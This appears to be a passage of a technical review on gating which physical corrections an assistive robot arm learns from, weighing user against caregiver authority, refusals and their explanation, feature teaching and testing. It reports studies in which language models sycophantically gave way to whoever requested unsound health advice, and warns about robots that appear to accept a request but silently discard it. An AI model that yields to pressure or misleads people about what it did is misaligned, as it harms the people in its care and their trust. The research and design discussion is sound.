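Support moves the strength toward 1 and attack moves it toward 0. The robot picks the option with the highest final strength.

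For example, the option of carrying the cup low might have a base score of 0.5. The user's reason, that she can see over it, supports this option with a strength of 0.8. The caregiver's reason, that the cup will hit the bottle, attacks it with a strength of 0.4. Then E is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, E² / (1 + E²) is about 0.14, and the option's final strength is 0.57. For carrying the cup high, the caregiver's reason is the support and the user's is the attack, which gives 0.43, so the robot carries the cup low. If the caregiver's reason has a strength of 0.9 instead, E is −0.1, the low option falls to 0.495, and the high option rises to 0.505, so the robot carries the cup high.

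A difference of 0.01 determines how she drinks. The published algorithm treats only an exact tie as unresolved, and the robot might then, for example, ask people for more reasons. A gate should treat a near tie as unresolved too and hold the correction.

The number of reasons matters too. If the caregiver offers two reasons with a strength of 0.5 each, they add up to 1.0 and outweigh the user's single reason at 0.8. He could reach that total by splitting one reason in two. This puts someone who speaks slowly or with difficulty at a disadvantage. Stegner and colleagues found that some residents' speech was nearly impossible for a robot to recognise, so their reasons might never enter the network.

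### The frailty-assessment case study

Civit, Andriella and colleagues illustrated their method with a robot that guides older people through balance and walking tests. When a test goes wrong, the caregiver and the older person may disagree about whether to repeat it.

In one of their examples, the caregiver wants to repeat tests and gives two reasons, while the other person is short of time. With every base score at 0.5, repeating gets a strength of 0.6 and not repeating gets 0.4. Then the person loses balance, which activates an argument that there is a risk of falling and a second argument that supports it. The strength of repeating falls to 0.495 and the strength of not repeating rises to 0.505, so the robot stops repeating tests. The change needs no retraining and anyone can trace which argument caused it, both of which would be hard to achieve with a learned model.

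They also computed the outcome for every combination of active arguments, again with base scores of 0.5. When the caregiver opposed repeating and the care recipient wanted it, the robot chose not to repeat in 92.2% of 128 combinations. With the roles reversed, it chose not to repeat in 83.2% of 262,144 combinations. The robot therefore leaned toward caution whichever person asked for it. But these percentages weight all combinations equally, and real people won't produce them equally often. Any one of four observations activates the risk of falling, so it is active in 15 of every 16 combinations. Without the fall-risk arguments, the reversed case was much closer, at 39.2% for repeating and 49.5% against, with the rest tied.

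The sensitivity analysis varied the base score of the fall-risk argument from 0 to 1. As the score rose, the robot chose to repeat less often, and eventually never when the risk was present. In the example above, the formula puts the switch at a base score of 0.375, so whoever sets the base score determines the outcome before the user or caregiver says anything.

The layout of the network matters about as much as the scores. Arguments connected directly to an option shifted its strength by 0.11 to 0.15, while indirect ones shifted it by about 0.01 or less. "A family member is waiting" was indirect because it only supported "I'm short on time". If a designer had connected it directly to the option, it could have shifted the option's strength roughly ten times as much.

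Health professionals and care recipients helped produce the arguments in design sessions, but the researchers evaluated the method by calculation. No real caregiver and care recipient used it to settle a disagreement. The researchers set nearly all the base scores to 0.5 themselves. They suggest that a caregiver's arguments about health might deserve higher scores, but warn that this could systematically favour caregivers at the expense of the care recipient's autonomy. They also expect some people to try to manipulate the result.

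*From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (Civit, Rago and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by part of the same group, converts a user's ranking of reasons into scores. The user also marks any reason that matters much more than the next. In one example, a robot can feed someone slowly or fast. With every score at 0.5, fast wins by 0.505 to 0.5. For a user who puts safety first and enjoyment last, slow wins by 0.54 to 0.45. Ranking reasons is easier than choosing numerical scores, but it produces only one person's scores. If the user and the caregiver rank the same reasons differently, the robot needs another rule to choose between the rankings. *Learning Preferences and Resolving Conflicts in Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, 2026) lists user studies as future work, including some with feeding robots.

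For the arm, the network is probably more useful for laying out a disagreement than for settling it. Showing the user and caregiver that their disagreement depends entirely on a bottle would help them more than showing them a strength of 0.505.

### Leaving the decision to a language model

Two recent studies suggest that using a language model instead of an explicit calculation to resolve conflicting corrections from the user and the caregiver would work poorly.

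Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, tested models that gave health advice in simulated conversations. In 112 cases about older people, the same ill-advised request came either from the patient or from the patient's adult child. By the fifth exchange, the request had increased the share of sound advice that turned unsound by 35.4 percentage points when the patient made it and by 33.4 points when the child did. The models thus gave way about equally to either, and the difference was not significant. When the child was asking, the models seldom raised the question of what the patient wanted, doing so in 12.6% of the responses where the advice had become unsound and 17.5% of the final responses where it had stayed sound.

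Explicitly instructing the models to put the patient's care first helped somewhat. In cases about children, it lowered Claude Sonnet 5's failure rate from 56.7% to 42.1%, but a much smaller model's rate fell only from 80.8% to 77.2%. The simulated caregivers kept repeating their requests, which real caregivers may not do, and the models were giving advice, not controlling a robot. But a model that yields to whoever is talking will still tend to side with the caregiver, who can usually talk more than the patient.

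*RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested ten models that roboticists use on images of household scenes, asking them to choose between actions that each favoured a different value, such as privacy or safety. When the instructions told the models to prioritise a value that went against their usual preference, they chose the wrong action about 80% of the time. Writing "the user decides about comfort" in a prompt is therefore not enough, and ordinary code should decide whose correction the robot stores. A language model can still help by putting people's reasons into plain words or suggesting that somebody move the bottle.

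### What users, carers and the public say

In Robohub's online poll *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015), 325 people considered a 68-year-old woman who asked her care robot for alcohol after her doctor had told her to stop drinking. More than three quarters said the robot should bring it at least some of the time if she owned the robot, but fewer than half said so if somebody else owned it. Answers were similar for a man recovering from a stroke who asked for junk food. However, respondents split evenly when asked directly whether ownership should matter.

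Ownership would be a bad way to decide whose correction an assistive arm follows. An insurer or a health service may own the arm, and a user who couldn't afford her own would then have less say over her cup than a richer user. The poll was also about single requests for something harmful, whereas most corrections are about comfort. Some of the comments are more helpful than the totals, such as one person's proposal that the patient and the doctor go through the programming together.

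Jenkins and Draper (2015), in *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship*, report on 21 focus groups with 123 older people, professional carers and informal carers in the UK, France and the Netherlands. In one case the groups discussed, Louis, aged 75, plays poker online through his robot and won't let it tell his family when he falls. His family wants to reprogram it. Some older people and informal carers thought the gambling was his own business. Professional carers usually agreed, provided he had the mental capacity to decide. Some of them suspected the family was protecting its inheritance.

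Older people were sometimes more sympathetic to the family than the professionals were. One said that "the children are the ones who have to pick up the pieces afterwards". The groups were firmer about medical matters. Participants largely felt that Louis's daughters-in-law should have consulted a professional before taking away his walking sticks to make him use a frame. Many also thought that his sons had more right to intervene than his daughters-in-law, even though the women did as much of the caring. A gate with a single "family" role would miss distinctions that matter a great deal to some households.

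Caregivers can also misjudge what a disabled person wants from a robot. Jayaraman, Cruz-Sandoval and colleagues (2024), in *What a healthcare worker wants, what a disabled person needs*, describe design sessions with five people who had dementia or mild cognitive impairment and eight care professionals. The participants with cognitive impairments wanted an active robot that would support their independence and help them learn. One insisted that "the machine shouldn't think for me". The professionals mostly imagined a more passive robot for physical care and company. In a second set of sessions, nine health workers designed robots to assess cancer patients' pain, but neither of the two patients who took part wanted help with that. These samples are tiny, and the researchers decline to say whose view should prevail. Still, the findings give designers a reason not to accept a well-meaning caregiver's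 guess as the user's own preference.

### How far the user's final say should go

The user has a strong claim to the final say over her own cup. She experiences every delivery, while a caregiver sees only some of them, and she can feel things that he can't. She also can't get around a decision she dislikes as easily as the user in the soda example, who can get up and fetch a can. If the robot sides with her caregiver, she has to drink the way he prefers.

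A user's disability is not a reason to limit what she can decide. People often take difficulty moving or speaking as evidence that someone can't make decisions, but it isn't. Some users, however, have impaired judgement. *Somebody That I Used to Know* (Kubota, Pourebadi and colleagues, 2021) describes a woman with dementia, diabetes and cancer who felt ill and wanted more than ten ice lollies a day. Caregivers suggested that a robot could "be the bad guy" and refuse her, so that they wouldn't have to. Kubota and colleagues recognise that this would relieve an exhausted caregiver, but think it is risky to give either the user or the robot full control. They discuss having the robot explain or offer a distraction, but admit that even a gentle distraction restricts the woman's choice.

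They also point out that judgement can vary within a day, since many people with dementia become more confused toward evening. A robot should not try to diagnose this from how someone pushes it. A clinician can assess whether the user is able to make a particular kind of decision, then record the result and a review date. Someone who can't manage a diet safely may still know how high she wants her cup.

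If the user can't make a decision, whoever makes it for her should try to work out what she would want. Mishra and colleagues cite American medical guidance that people who decide for a patient should go by the patient's known wishes or best interests, not by their own preferences alone. Her stored profile is useful because it records what she chose when she could, but it becomes less reliable as her condition and tastes change.

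Caregivers' own interests also matter. Jenkins and Draper argue that a serious interest of a carer can outweigh a trivial one of the older person, and give the example of gambling debts that relatives might inherit. There is also a practical reason to listen to caregivers. In *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* (2026), seven participants suggested that a caregiver's tolerance for a system strongly affects whether people keep using it. If a robot messages the caregiver about every disagreement, it may soon go unused. Having to wipe the tray more often is a reason to look for a compromise, but it doesn't entitle him to change her settings. If the arm swings close to his head, the safety limit should protect him whatever she prefers.

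Put together, these points suggest who should be able to confirm a lasting change.

| Change | Who can confirm it | What happens if someone objects |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort, such as the cup's height or route | User | Her choice applies, and the robot holds the objection |
| Relaxing a clinical limit | Clinician, with the user's agreement | The limit stays until a set date for review |
| Reducing a caregiver's distance from the arm | That caregiver, within the fixed limits | The larger distance applies |
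| Who has authority over what | User, together with a clinician or advocate | Nothing changes until they have met |

The second row needs the review date. Suppose the user understands and accepts the risk of the robot bringing the cup closer, but her clinician disagrees. If the limit stays until they agree, the clinician can keep it in place by doing nothing. A review should bring in a second clinician, and if the risk falls only on the user, her considered decision should normally settle the matter, within the limits that nobody may relax.

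None of this applies to the delivery in progress. Anyone can stop the arm. If two people push it in opposite directions near her face, it should move away from her. The robot should not change its stored weights in response to either push until it has found out what happened.

Coercion is harder to deal with. Some participants in Jenkins and Draper's study feared that domineering carers would take control of the robot. The user may depend on her caregiver to charge the arm, fill the cup and put it within reach, so she may agree to 30 cm because he is standing there. Holding a correction until both people agree makes this worse, because it gives him a reason to press her. The robot can ask her again when he is out of the room, and the designer can prevent caregivers from editing her profile or deleting log entries. But he will notice if the cup is back at 10 cm the next morning, and she will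 have to face his reaction. Jenkins and Draper recommend that people agree on the terms of a robot's use in advance. If someone from outside the household joins that discussion and occasionally repeats it with her alone, she will at least have a chance to say what she wants without him listening.

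## After a refusal: telling the user and teaching the missing feature

When the robot refuses to learn from a push, the user can't tell at first. She pushes the cup away from her face, the arm gives way, and the rest of the delivery goes as she wanted. She finds out only at the next delivery, when the cup comes just as close as before. Even then, she doesn't know whether her push was too weak, the robot has no feature for what she wants, or a safety limit blocked the change.

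### What a silent refusal leads to

After a refusal, a user's natural response is to push again, harder. One of the ten people who tried the learning arm built by Losey and colleagues thought that pushing hard enough sometimes made it "fall into another mode", though it had no such mode. Pushing harder makes things worse for the user with the cup, because a stronger push with the same aim lowers the robot's situational confidence.

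Stolzenwald and Mayol-Cuevas (2019), in *Rebellion and Obedience*, tested a more extreme case. Eighteen people used a handheld robot to move blocks on a screen, while an eye tracker predicted which block each person wanted next. In one mode, the robot aimed at the least likely block without explanation. People were more frustrated than when it followed their choice (p = 0.019), and they made more corrective movements. But some gave in and followed the robot, and one found this easier because it took less thought.

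Giving up is harder for a designer to notice than frustration. *Feature determination from powered wheelchair user joystick input characteristics* notes that wheelchair users may not report that a chair is hard to drive because they fear losing it, think nothing can be done, or "have given up asking". The remark is about wheelchair settings, but the same could happen with an arm. Corrections would stop appearing in the log, and a designer could easily mistake this for success.

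Temporary compliance can also mislead the user, because an arm that yields to a push and then silently discards it appears to have accepted the correction. With unethical requests in mind, Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) warn in *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’* against robots that appear to accept a request but never carry it out, because people form a wrong idea of the robot and may lose trust when they discover the truth.

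### What to tell her

The robot should tell her that it did what she asked for now, what it has not learned, why not, and what she can do next. After a push that its features can't explain, the message might be:

> "I moved the cup where you pushed it, but I'll bring the next one the usual way. I couldn't tell what you wanted to change. You can show me, tell me, or leave it."

After a push that ran into a safety limit, it might be:

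> "The cup is 6 cm from your face, which is as close as I can bring it. The limit will be the same next time. Your therapist set it. I can ask her to review it, or a longer straw might help."

In the first message, the robot admits that it doesn't know why the push scored low. The second message gives the limit as a number straight away, whereas the therapist who tested *FEAST* had to ask for the number. In it, the robot also doesn't ask whether the user wanted the cup closer, because the question would suggest that a yes could change the limit.

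The two messages need different timing. When the arm stiffens at a limit, she feels it at once and may push harder, so the robot should immediately give a short cue, such as "that's the limit", and save the rest of the message until she has finished drinking. After an unexplained push, the robot doesn't need to give a cue during the delivery, but it should give the message before the next delivery.

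The robot shouldn't announce every refusal, because a user with frequent spasms would hear about each one, sometimes in front of visitors. When inputs were probably accidents, the robot only needs to record them in a log she can read, until they start to recur. It also shouldn't say medical reasons aloud, but should show them on her own screen if she asks.

### How people react when a robot declines

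People seem to want an explanation whenever a robot fails to do what they asked. In *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020), 372 people watched videos of a robot failing to hand over a cup, and they wanted it to explain itself in all six versions. When it shook its head without moving its arm, they wanted to know why it had disobeyed. Explanations also seem to help when an AI system refuses to answer a question. In an exploratory analysis in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people viewed refusals less negatively when they came with an explanation (p = 0.004), while the number of refusals made no significant difference overall.

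Mirsky and Stone (2021) argue in *Intelligent Disobedience and AI Rebel Agents in Assistive Robotics* that refusing can be part of the job for robots that assist disabled people, as it is for guide dogs. A good guide dog disobeys a command that would lead its owner into danger. They divide this ability into five stages: identifying the general objectives, identifying what the person wants at the moment, recognising the person's plan, checking whether the command is consistent with all of these, and mediating if it isn't. One of their examples is a wheelchair that slows down at a busy road while its driver keeps accelerating. Another, which involves no danger, is a cane that directs its owner around a blocked route. They add that the person should be able to understand and accept the change.

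Mirsky and Stone's argument for disobedience supports refusing to relax a safety limit better than it supports refusing to learn from a push the robot can't explain. The argument relies on the robot deeply understanding what its owner intends. A robot that can't explain a push lacks that understanding, so it has a reason not to change its weights but no reason to think it knows better than its owner.

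Mirsky and Stone ran no user study, but others have asked people to judge refusals described in short texts. In *Constructive Disobedience and Trust in Human-Agent Interaction*, Briggs and Wasylyshyn (2025) had 55 staff from two US Navy centres compare two warehouse robots that were ordered to put down a load in front of an emergency exit. One answered "Okay" and obeyed, while the other declined and cited the safety rules. On a seven-point scale of willingness to rely on the robot, the one that declined averaged 4.38 and the obedient one 2.86, though people rated the robot that declined as slightly less predictable. Some of the largest differences were on items about providing information, so part of the gain may come from the explanation rather than the refusal.

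*When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) found a larger gap. Its 54 participants, mostly aged 18 to 24 and living in Ukraine, read descriptions of ten risky requests. Trust averaged 2.84 out of 7 when the robot complied, 6.11 when it refused and expressed concern, and 6.20 when it refused and offered a safer alternative. The study didn't include a refusal without an explanation, so it can't show how much the explanation added, but it gives some support for mentioning the straw.

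In both studies the robot was right to refuse. A gate will sometimes refuse wrongly, and Briggs and Wasylyshyn suspect that people could come to trust such a robot less than one that always obeys. They had not yet tested this. The participants also only read about robots, so their reactions may differ from those of a user who has to drink from the cup.

People may also defer to a refusal too readily. Briggs and colleagues describe an experiment in which people told a small robot to knock over towers of cans. The robot protested when they chose the red tower, which it had just built. Nearly everyone who still had other towers left turned to those, and between a third and a half of participants ended the task before the robot stopped protesting, though it would have obeyed after three repeated requests. A user could likewise give up on a reasonable wish after one refusal, so the message should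 always include something she can do next.

The robot's tone matters too. In another of their experiments, 58 people watched videos of a robot declining a minor request (for a hint in a board game) or a serious one (to look inside somebody's wallet). The robot answered with a mild question or a rebuke. Its likeability fell clearly only when it rebuked someone for the minor request. Pushing a cup isn't misconduct, so the robot should state the limit without reproach.

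### Teaching a feature by moving the arm

If she chooses "show me", the robot needs a way to learn the missing feature. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) introduced FERL, the method that most later work builds on. The user gives the robot a few feature traces, which are movements that start where the missing feature is strong and end where it is weak. To teach closeness to her face, the user would start with the gripper near her face and move it away until the distance felt comfortable, then repeat from other heights and in other directions.

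She doesn't have to put numbers on anything, because the robot uses only the order of the positions along the trace. A neural network φ gives each position s a value, and the probability that s has more of the feature than s' is

P(s > s') = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s')))

Training adjusts the network to minimise

loss = −Σ log P(s > s') − ½ Σ log[P(a > b) · P(b > a)]

The first sum covers every pair of positions s and s' in the same trace where s comes before s'. If the network gives the earlier position a value of 0.8 and the later one 0.3, the pair adds 0.47 to the loss. If the values are reversed, it adds 0.97. The second sum covers pairs of starting points and pairs of end points from different traces, and is smallest when both positions in each pair have the same value. A trace with 31 positions contains 465 ordered pairs, so ten traces give 4,650, which is why the method needs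 so few movements.

The robot can then learn from the push it couldn't explain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the push lowered the new closeness feature from 0.6 to 0.4 and that α is 1. Its weight, which starts at zero, becomes 0 − 1 × (0.4 − 0.6) = 0.2, and the robot keeps the next cup further from her face. Bobu and colleagues update only the feature that changed most, which they take to be the new one, so the height weight doesn't change.

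The test of FERL used a real robot arm and three tasks, each with one feature missing. People who knew the method well gave the traces. The baseline was deep inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network on full demonstrations of the task. FERL's objectives were closer to the true one however much data the robot had (p < 0.0001), even though the baseline received more data points. The robot also planned better paths with FERL (p = 0.0001).

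Twelve newcomers, nearly all men and all with technical backgrounds, then taught three features with ten traces each. Because of the pandemic, they used a mouse and a simulated arm, which several found frustrating. Their features were much closer to the experts' than to random ones. Objectives built on these features beat the alternative, even though it had the advantage of experts' demonstrations on the real arm. However, experts supplied the corrections that set the weights, and the researchers told the newcomers which feature to teach. Nobody had to push the arm for their own reasons, learn that the robot didn't understand, and then work out how to teach it. In a longer 2022 version, Bobu and colleagues found less clear gains when newcomers taught every feature from scratch.

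The starting point of a trace is also a problem for this user. A trace is supposed to begin where the feature is strongest, which here means with the gripper touching her face, and the protected constraint rightly prevents that. An optional setting in FERL helps by letting her rate the start of a trace from 0 to 10, so a trace that begins at the 6 cm limit might get a 7.

### Moving the object and not the arm

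Traces made with the arm, like pushes, can fail to distinguish her face from a laptop beside it. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* proposes a method called FERRET (October 2026) for such cases. The arm repeats the same motion while a person moves an object, until the motion becomes acceptable. Since the arm's motion never changes, only the object's new position can explain why it became acceptable.

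The most successful version, the relational model, describes a scene by the gripper's position relative to each object, along with the object's type and attributes, such as whether it is open or hot. A small network g scores each of these relations r, and the model combines the scores as

τ log Σ exp(g(r)/τ), with τ = 0.5

before rescaling the result to lie between 0 and 1. The formula gives roughly the highest single score. If the laptop scores 2 and a cup scores 0, the result is 2.01, so the laptop decides the outcome. Moving the laptop 20 cm to the left has the same effect on its relation as moving the gripper 20 cm to the right, so the model can learn from either. But moving the gripper changes the relations to all the objects at once, while moving the laptop changes only one. That is why, in the test described earlier, this model could tell the laptop from the irrelevant cup only when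 the researchers moved the laptop.

The researchers also taught the robot to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. FERL has no input for attributes and learned the same thing for open and closed cups. Two graph-based versions of FERRET made almost no errors with the closed cup. The same method could help the user who wants her own cup carried higher only when the laptop is open. Teaching the condition doubled the number of traces, though, because the robot also needed examples in which the person had no preference.

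The researchers ran no user study, so nobody yet knows whether people find it natural to correct a robot by rearranging a table. The method also suits one of this user's wishes poorly. If the object that matters is her face, she can't easily move it, and moving her wheelchair also moves the arm mounted on it. Somebody could move the laptop instead. If she says the cup is still too close wherever the laptop stands, the robot can record that the laptop makes no difference.

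### What each method asks of her

Under the invented effort values used earlier, ten guided movements take as much effort as 20 pushes. If the robot would otherwise keep refusing the same correction, teaching it makes up for that effort within four days. But she may not have the strength to do all ten movements in one session. Each trace is independent of the others, so she could give two a day.

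| Method | What she does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding the arm | Ten long movements | Very tiring, and starts near her face |
| Arm moves slowly, she stops it | Ten switch presses | The robot has to guess a direction |
| Caregiver moves the arm or an object | Gives directions and judges the result | May teach what he thinks she means |
| Virtual scene | Moves a simulated arm or object | Depends on controls she can use |
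| Words | Names what matters | The robot may measure the wrong thing |

Stopping a moving arm looks like the most promising way for a user with a reliable switch to teach the missing feature. A trace only needs to put positions in order, so the arm can move on its own until she presses the switch to end the trace. If a press takes half the effort of a push, she can make ten presses with the effort of five pushes. Bobu and colleagues suggest something similar, in which the robot chooses the starting positions where it would learn most. Nobody has tested either idea with disabled users.

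Having a caregiver do the teaching by hand saves her more effort, and FERRET suits him well because moving a laptop takes no skill. She should still judge the resulting delivery herself. In a virtual scene, a simulated gripper can start right at a simulated face without hurting anyone. But the mouse, which annoyed students, would be worse for her, and a headset might be too. Drawing may suit some people better. *AnyUser* (2026) describes a system for instructing a home robot by sketching on a camera image, and its 32 participants included older adults. However, the system was built for giving tasks, not for teaching features.

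Words take the least effort for someone who can speak, but "not so close" doesn't specify close to what. They are probably most useful for narrowing the search for the missing feature. Bobu and colleagues found that their network learned better from either positions or orientations alone than from both together, and an automatic method picked the right one about 85% of the time. The robot could instead ask the user whether the problem was the cup's position or its tilt.

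### Checking the new feature against the refused push

FERL doesn't test whether the new feature explains the original push. It goes straight to the update, so a badly taught feature gets a weight anyway. A gate should repeat its checks first:

1. **Test the traces against each other.** Train the network on half of them and see whether it puts the positions in the other half in the right order. If it does little better than chance, the traces don't describe one consistent feature.
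2. **Score the saved push again.** Compute β̂ for the new feature alone, as in the original test.
3. **Try other saved pushes.** The feature should explain the similar ones, and shouldn't suddenly explain pushes that she has confirmed were about height.
4. **Plan a delivery with the proposed weight.** The cup should move the way she pushed it, and the plan must stay within every protected constraint.
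5. **Let her compare.** Show her the old and new deliveries, with an empty cup or on a screen, and store the change only if she prefers the new one.

In the earlier example, height had only an 8% chance of explaining a push with a squared effort of 10. If the least squared effort needed for the same effect on closeness, the new feature, is 9.5, closeness has a 94% chance of explaining the original push, so the robot can go on to the next step. If the user taught the feature poorly and the least squared effort is only 6, β̂ is about 0.9 and the chance is about 20%, so the robot should still refuse.

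The second step is a fair test only if the traces didn't depend on the push. When the arm moves by itself and she stops it, the robot may have chosen the direction based on her unexplained pushes. If so, the new feature will explain those pushes even if it is wrong. The robot should therefore reserve at least one push for the test before choosing a direction. Even a fair test can't show whether the feature tracks her face or a laptop beside it, so one of the deliveries in the last step should be made without the laptop there.

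The user's confidence cannot replace these checks. In the FERL study, people believed more strongly that they had taught a feature well after seeing what the robot had learned, but the researchers caution that participants may have wanted to be positive.

If the feature fails, the robot should remove it rather than keep it at a weight of zero, because every spare feature makes a later accidental correction more likely to look deliberate. The robot should tell her that the lesson didn't work and that it will bring the cup the usual way. It should then offer a different method from the table, since asking her for ten more traces of the same kind would probably just tire her out.

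## Setting the thresholds, testing the gate and undoing mistakes

Each check so far has its own threshold, and a designer has to combine the checks into one procedure that gives every push a single outcome. In the version below, the words in capitals show what happens in the robot's memory.

```
When an input arrives:

 1. Is it a stop command?
       Stop the arm at once. There is nothing to learn.
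 2. Move with the input, within the safety limits.
       Log it, and wait until it ends.
 3. Was it probably an accident?
       REFUSE. Tell her only if it keeps happening.
 4. Is it unclear who made it?
       HOLD.
 5. Do the known features fail to explain it?
       HOLD. If similar ones build up, offer to learn a feature.
 6. Would the likeliest lesson weaken a protected constraint?
       REFUSE. Name the limit and who can change it.
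 7. Could it mean more than one thing?
       If a question is worth its cost, ask once the arm is at rest,
       then run step 6 on the answer.
       If not, or if the answer is unclear, HOLD.
 8. Does somebody else have the final say over this setting?
       HOLD until that person confirms.
 9. Does the new setting fail on stored deliveries?
       REFUSE. Log the failure.
10. Otherwise LEARN, on trial.
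       LEARN A LITTLE if step 5 was a close call.
```

The stop command comes first because it has to work even when everything after it is slow or broken. An arm moving at 20 cm a second would travel another 40 cm if the stop had to wait two seconds for a language model to interpret a remark.

A correction has to pass all of the later steps, so the robot would learn much the same lessons whatever their order. But the order affects how much effort a refusal requires from the user and which reason she hears, so the safety limits come before any question to her.

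Checking the limits first can also lead the robot to learn the wrong lesson. Suppose a push could mean "lower" or "closer", and the cup is already as close as the limit allows. The robot can't learn "closer", but that doesn't make "lower" any more likely to be what she meant. If "closer" was the better explanation, the robot should refuse the correction and say which limit it reached, rather than learn "lower" because that is allowed.

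### What the base rate does to the gate

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user makes 200 apparent corrections and the robot should refuse to learn from 20 of them. If the gate flags 80% of the 20 bad corrections and 15% of the 180 good ones, it flags 16 bad corrections and 27 good ones. Most of the flags are wrong, even with a modest error rate on good corrections, because good corrections outnumber bad ones nine to one.

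The gate is still useful. Of the 157 corrections it lets through, only 4 are bad, or 2.5%, compared with 10% without a gate.

The table shows what happens as the threshold gets stricter, assuming that the scores of good and bad corrections follow bell curves of equal width and that the user always answers the robot's questions correctly. The last two columns use the penalties from the earlier example about asking: 5 for learning a bad correction, 1 for refusing a good one and 0.3 for a question.

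| Bad corrections caught | Bad ones learned | Good ones flagged | Total flagged | Penalty if the robot refuses every flagged correction | Penalty if it asks about each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no gate) | 20 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 15 | 55 | 54.5 |
| 80% | 4 | 27 | 43 | 47 | 32.9 |
| 90% | 2 | 50 | 68 | 60 | 30.4 |
| 95% | 1 | 73 | 92 | 78 | 32.6 |

Raising the threshold from 80% to 90% catches two more bad corrections, but it adds 25 questions if the robot asks, or loses 23 more lessons if it refuses. Raising it to 95% catches one more and adds another 24 questions. A robot that asks can use a stricter threshold than one that refuses, except when she is tired. If each question is given a weight of 0.5, the 80% setting becomes the best of these, at 41.5.

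These results depend heavily on the penalty for a lost lesson. If she has to repeat a refused push at each of six deliveries, so that a wrong refusal carries a penalty of 6, the robot that refuses everything it flags at the 80% setting scores 182, which is worse than having no gate. If she can undo a wrong lesson so easily that its penalty is only 1, the 50% setting scores 15 and the 80% setting 31. A good undo button therefore allows a more lenient gate for matters of comfort, but not for the safety limits, because she can't undo an injury.

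The base rate of bad inputs also differs between users. If spasms make 100 of a user's 200 inputs bad, the same gate would flag 95 inputs, 80 of them correctly, but 19% of the inputs the robot learned from would still be bad. For a user with only 2 bad inputs in 200, about 95% of the flags would be mistakes. The designer should therefore estimate the rate from each user's calibration data.

The checks' errors also add up. If six independent checks each wrongly stop 3% of good corrections, together they stop about 17%. A team that tunes each check separately can easily miss this, because each one looks fine alone.

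### Testing with planted mistakes

In ordinary use, nobody knows for certain what the user meant by a push, so nobody can count the gate's errors directly. A tester can instead plant corrections whose right outcome is known in advance and count the gate's errors on those.

Shankar and colleagues ran a similar test on the language model that checks their robot's rules. They put structural errors into rules that clinicians had approved, producing 360 broken versions, and the model scored the errors correctly 96.94% of the time. But they planted only the kinds of error they had told the model to look for. A gate needs a harder test that includes every kind of bad correction it may receive.

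| Kind of bad correction | How to plant it | Right outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | Play back spasms and leaning recorded while she rested | Refuse |
| Missing feature | Remove a feature from the robot, then replay her pushes about it | Hold as unexplained |
| Weakened limit | Make a run of small pushes toward the face, using a dummy | Refuse and name the limit |
| Ambiguous | Change two features equally with one push | Ask or hold |
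| Wrong person | Have a caregiver change her cup's height, sometimes with her joystick | Hold |

The test must pair every planted mistake with a good correction that resembles it, such as a deliberate push as jerky as a spasm. Otherwise, a gate that refused every correction would get a perfect score.

The test has to be large. If the gate stops all 20 planted pushes toward the face, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% at the same level takes about 300 pushes without a failure.

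No user could make that many. Participants in Shankar and colleagues' study also compared pairs of robot settings on video. They got through about 41 of the 153 comparisons in 30 minutes, when the researchers stopped them to prevent extreme fatigue. Pushing an arm would be more tiring. Most of the test therefore has to use recordings in simulation or on a test rig, with short live sessions to confirm that the recordings are realistic. Slightly altered copies of one spasm don't count as separate trials, so the recordings should come from different days.

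A reasonable plan would be four live sessions of about 15 pushes each: one on a rested morning, one in the evening, one after something tiring such as physiotherapy, and one on another morning a few weeks later. Different users should do the sessions in different orders, with a proper rest between them. One of Shankar and colleagues' participants did the exhausting comparisons immediately before another method and then rated that method as much more effort, which the researchers attributed to leftover fatigue.

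The tester should report these measures separately for each user and session:

- false acceptances, as a share of the bad corrections of each kind
- false rejections, as a share of the good corrections, counting any that the robot held and never returned to
- effort, as the number of pushes, the time spent pushing and the questions answered for each lesson learned
- repeats, as the share of refusals after which she makes a similar push within the next few deliveries
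- the number of deliveries for which a wrong lesson lasts before she undoes it

An average over users can hide the person who most needs help. If nine users have 5% of their good corrections refused and the tenth has 60%, the average is 10.5%, which sounds acceptable. There may also not be many users to average over. Kinova's recall of its Jaco arm over a fire risk covered 949 units worldwide, according to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in *Class 1 Device Recall Jaco* (2024). With about that many users, a problem that affects one in 500 would reach about two people.

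Once the arm is at home, the robot asks only about corrections it has flagged, so it finds out about good ones it nearly refused but not about bad ones it let through. Asking about a random sample of accepted corrections doesn't help much. In the first example, asking about 10 of the 157 would find a bad one only about a quarter of the time. Pushes that reverse a recent lesson are a better sign that the gate let a bad correction through, and they take no extra effort from her.

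### Vetting a change before it lasts

When a correction passes every other check, the robot can still test it by planning stored deliveries with the old and new weights and comparing the results. These deliveries should include awkward cases, such as a full cup, an open laptop and a day when she sat lower in her chair.

The FDA's guidance on AI in medical devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), recommends comparing a changed device with the original version as well as with the last one. Suppose the robot accepts any change that moves the cup's path by less than 2 cm. Ten changes of 1 cm in the same direction would each pass when compared with the previous version, yet together they would move the path 10 cm. A comparison with the original would show the drift by the second change, when the total reaches 2 cm. For a comfort setting, the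 robot shouldn't refuse just because the total is large, since she may well have wanted all ten changes. It should show her how far the path has moved from the original and ask whether that is right.

If a change fails its tests and the cause can't be fixed, the FDA expects the manufacturer to record the failure and leave the device as it was. The same rule makes sense for the gate.

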